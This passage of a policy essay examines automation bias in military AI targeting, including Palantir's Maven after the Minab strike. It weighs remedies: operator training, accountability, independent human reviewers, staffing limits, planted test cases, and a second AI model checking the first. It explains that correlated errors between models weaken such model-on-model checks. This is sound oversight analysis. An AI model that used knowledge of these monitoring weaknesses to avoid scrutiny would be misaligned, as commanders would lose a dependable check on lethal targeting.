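Warning people that software makes mistakes has limited value. Students in Skitka's study still followed most of the wrong instructions after a warning. Letting people experience the mistakes seems to work better. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced some of the program's failures in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The study was small.

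Training may also reduce one kind of error and not the other. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues taught students about automation bias. The students made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors. A trained analyst may therefore question a yellow box on a water tanker and still miss a launcher with no box around it. Lessons on omission errors probably need footage in which the software has marked nothing.

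The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but this does not prove that military training reduces deference. The academy selects its cadets, so they may have been more careful than the civilians before they enrolled. To isolate the effect of training, an academy could give a randomly chosen half of its cadets practice with failing software and test everyone some months later.

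Frequent changes of model make such training harder to maintain. Examples of one model's mistakes may not prepare operators well for the next model, and the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that generative models change too often for the Pentagon to test them once and leave them in service. They add that hurried evaluation can backfire, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has documented, and then work around it. They want new investment in training operators to avoid both too much trust and too little.

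Senior leaders also need training, since they may decide whether to go to war on the basis of AI-assisted intelligence. The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy distinguishes six kinds of learner, from people who lead AI work to those who only use the tools, but leaders often have little time for courses. One alternative is a role-playing game such as *Intelligence Rising*, in which players act as American and Chinese leaders and decide how to use AI. A similar game could include a persuasive AI briefing that turns out to be wrong. This might teach leaders to ask where a claim came from, but nobody has shown that the habit would last into a real crisis.

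### Answering for accuracy

Some of the deference in experiments may come from participants having nothing at stake. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did tasks from their own field found much weaker evidence of bias or none. That is encouraging for armed forces, though experts who must clear a queue of targets may have as much reason to hurry as online workers.

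If carelessness is part of the cause, making people answer for their decisions should reduce deference. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, wrongly deferred less often. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment in which 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task. Participants made more errors with an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time than with one that was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

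The result did not carry over to professionals. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes the researchers' parallel studies of students and pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots used to computerised cockpits through simulated flights. Telling the pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Those who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this does not show that the feeling caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Professional pilots may also have felt so responsible before the experiment that the instruction added little.

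Armed forces should be careful about what they hold people accountable for. The students improved when they were held accountable for accuracy, whereas the Pentagon's monthly reports measure how quickly its AI projects deploy and how much they shorten operations. An officer held accountable for speed has a reason to check less. Accountability also doesn't give an analyst more evidence, and one with 20 seconds and a single old image may only become the kind of scapegoat Elish describes.

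### A second reviewer and enough staff

Two people at the same screen may be no better than one at catching an automated aid's errors. In the 2000 experiment that included training on automation bias, pairs of students missed as many events that the aid failed to announce, and followed as many of its wrong instructions, as students working alone. Both members of a pair saw the same aid, and each could assume that the other was checking it.

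A second reviewer is more useful if they see neither the software's recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision. Many European breast-screening programmes offer a partial precedent, as two specialists read each mammogram. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the first reviewer catches 60 per cent of them, 20 remain. An equally good second reviewer who works independently would leave 8. One who sees that a colleague has already approved the target, and therefore catches only 20 per cent, would leave 16.

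Independent checks add about 83 hours of work at five minutes each. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the correct recommendations, about 80 cases will have at least one objection that someone has to settle. A headquarters could reserve the second review for strikes that can wait and might kill many people. It could also give one officer the standing job of arguing that a site is civilian. That officer would need access to fresh evidence and protection from commanders who dislike delay, or the objection would become a formality.

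Staffing limits how far these measures can reduce deference. According to GZERO Media (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson found that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Manson warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding as a result. If each target needed 30 minutes of human checking, 1,000 a day would require 63 people on eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 would require 313. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems used in Iran mostly performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

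If those extra 250 people don't exist, the remaining choice is to limit the pace. A platform could stop adding targets to the queue once the queue held more than the people on duty could review in a shift, with an exception for launchers about to fire. Some strikes would then be delayed or never made. No published trial appears to have measured whether such a limit reduces mistakes in a military headquarters.

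Records of overruled recommendations would help commanders see whether review works, but the rate alone is ambiguous. If officers reject 1 per cent of recommendations, the software may be excellent or the officers may be approving its output with little scrutiny. A headquarters could find out which by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many officers reject. Airports already do something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether screeners notice. Twenty planted cases per 1,000 would add 2 per cent to the workload. They would also give reviewers a regular reason to check carefully, which they lack when the software is very accurate. The platform would have to remove every planted recommendation before it could become an order, so exercises are the safest place to start.

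Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes post-operation reports on where AI helped or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Both depend on a record of what was on the screen, because operators can misremember it. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions afterwards often remembered warning signs that had never appeared, much as the crew of the Vincennes remembered an aircraft descending when it was not.

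### Maven's new warnings

After the Minab strike, the US military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a second-hand account of Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has added more open-source intelligence and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

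These changes address the fault in the Minab record. Software can check every file on a long list for conflicts, such as a database listing a naval facility where a public map shows a school, which no small team could do by hand. Targeting experts had suggested an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. Staff would then review only the conflicts. If the software flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and each took 30 minutes to resolve, the work would take 25 hours.

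The warnings also have gaps. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. A correction stored in one of them will not trigger a warning unless Maven can read it. Maven also cannot correct the official database, so another headquarters may use the same wrong entry until a person fixes it. Analysts who see the same unresolved warning for months may begin to dismiss it.

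The warnings also create a less visible problem, because they give people a new reason not to check files themselves. Some staff at Central Command had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the strike. They were wrong then, but the belief is now partly true, so an analyst may reasonably assume that a file without a warning has passed a check.

The effect of a second check depends on where it gets its data. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 targets, 20 have wrong records. Without warnings, analysts catch 8 of these and miss 12. Warning software is then added, but it relies mostly on the same database, so 15 of the wrong records match all the data available to it. It flags 4 of the other 5, and analysts correct those. If analysts still catch 40 per cent of the remaining 16, about 10 errors get through. If they relax and catch only 10 per cent, about 14 get through, more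 than the 12 missed without warnings.

The result is much better with independent data. If maps and recent images let the software flag 12 of the 20, only 8 remain, and even if analysts catch 10 per cent of those, about 7 get through. Adding new sources therefore matters more than improving the search of the old database. Public maps also have gaps, especially where few people use the services that update them, so a blank space on a map is weak evidence that a building is not a clinic.

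The screen could show what the software compared, so that analysts find the absence of a warning less reassuring. A message such as "No conflict with an image taken on 3 May" is useful to an analyst. An analyst who sees "No other source available" should look for one. If the platform leaves both files unmarked, the analyst cannot tell which one passed a check and which was never checked.

### One model checking another

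Adding a second AI model to review the first is cheap and fast, but the two may make the same mistakes. Two models that each miss 10 of 100 wrong records will both miss about one if their mistakes are independent, but could both miss more, say 6, if they tend to miss the same records.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found evidence of such overlap. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checking model from another supplier therefore does little to guarantee that its errors will be independent.

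Hiding the first model's answer from the second would help, as it would with a second human reviewer. An armed force could give the second model a new image without the label "naval facility" and ask what the building appears to be. A person could then investigate any disagreement. If the second model received only the first one's summary, it could check the grammar and logic but could not discover that the underlying record was seven years old.

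### Evidence from military users

None of the experiments above shows that a remedy made serving personnel reject more wrong advice from a system in use. In the closest military trial, which concerned the opposite problem, sailors aboard the USS Mason acted on more maintenance alerts after the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew. The table shows who took part in the main tests and how much time each remedy would take.

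| Remedy | Who took part | Result | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement before advice | Online participants | Less reliance on wrong advice | A first look at every item |
| Changing confidence display | Instructor pilots | Fewer stalls | Very little |
| Explanations | Online participants, factory workers, radiologists | Mixed | Time to read and check them |
| Practice with failures | 24 people in a laboratory | More checking | New lessons for each model |
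| Accountability for accuracy | Students and airline pilots | Helped students, no significant effect on pilots | More checking by each reviewer |
| Date warnings and Maven's new flags | No published test | Unknown | New images and resolving conflicts |

The best evidence for confidence displays comes from aviation, and the best evidence for a second reader comes from medicine. Pilots and clinicians usually learn the right answer sooner than a targeting cell does, because an aircraft stalls or a biopsy result comes back. Mixing test cases with known answers into the real workload would give military reviewers some of that feedback.

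Central Command could test its own changes by giving officers a mix of sound and faulty old target files and randomly assigning each officer to use Maven with or without the new warnings. The most useful result would be how many wrong records each group caught that the software had failed to flag.
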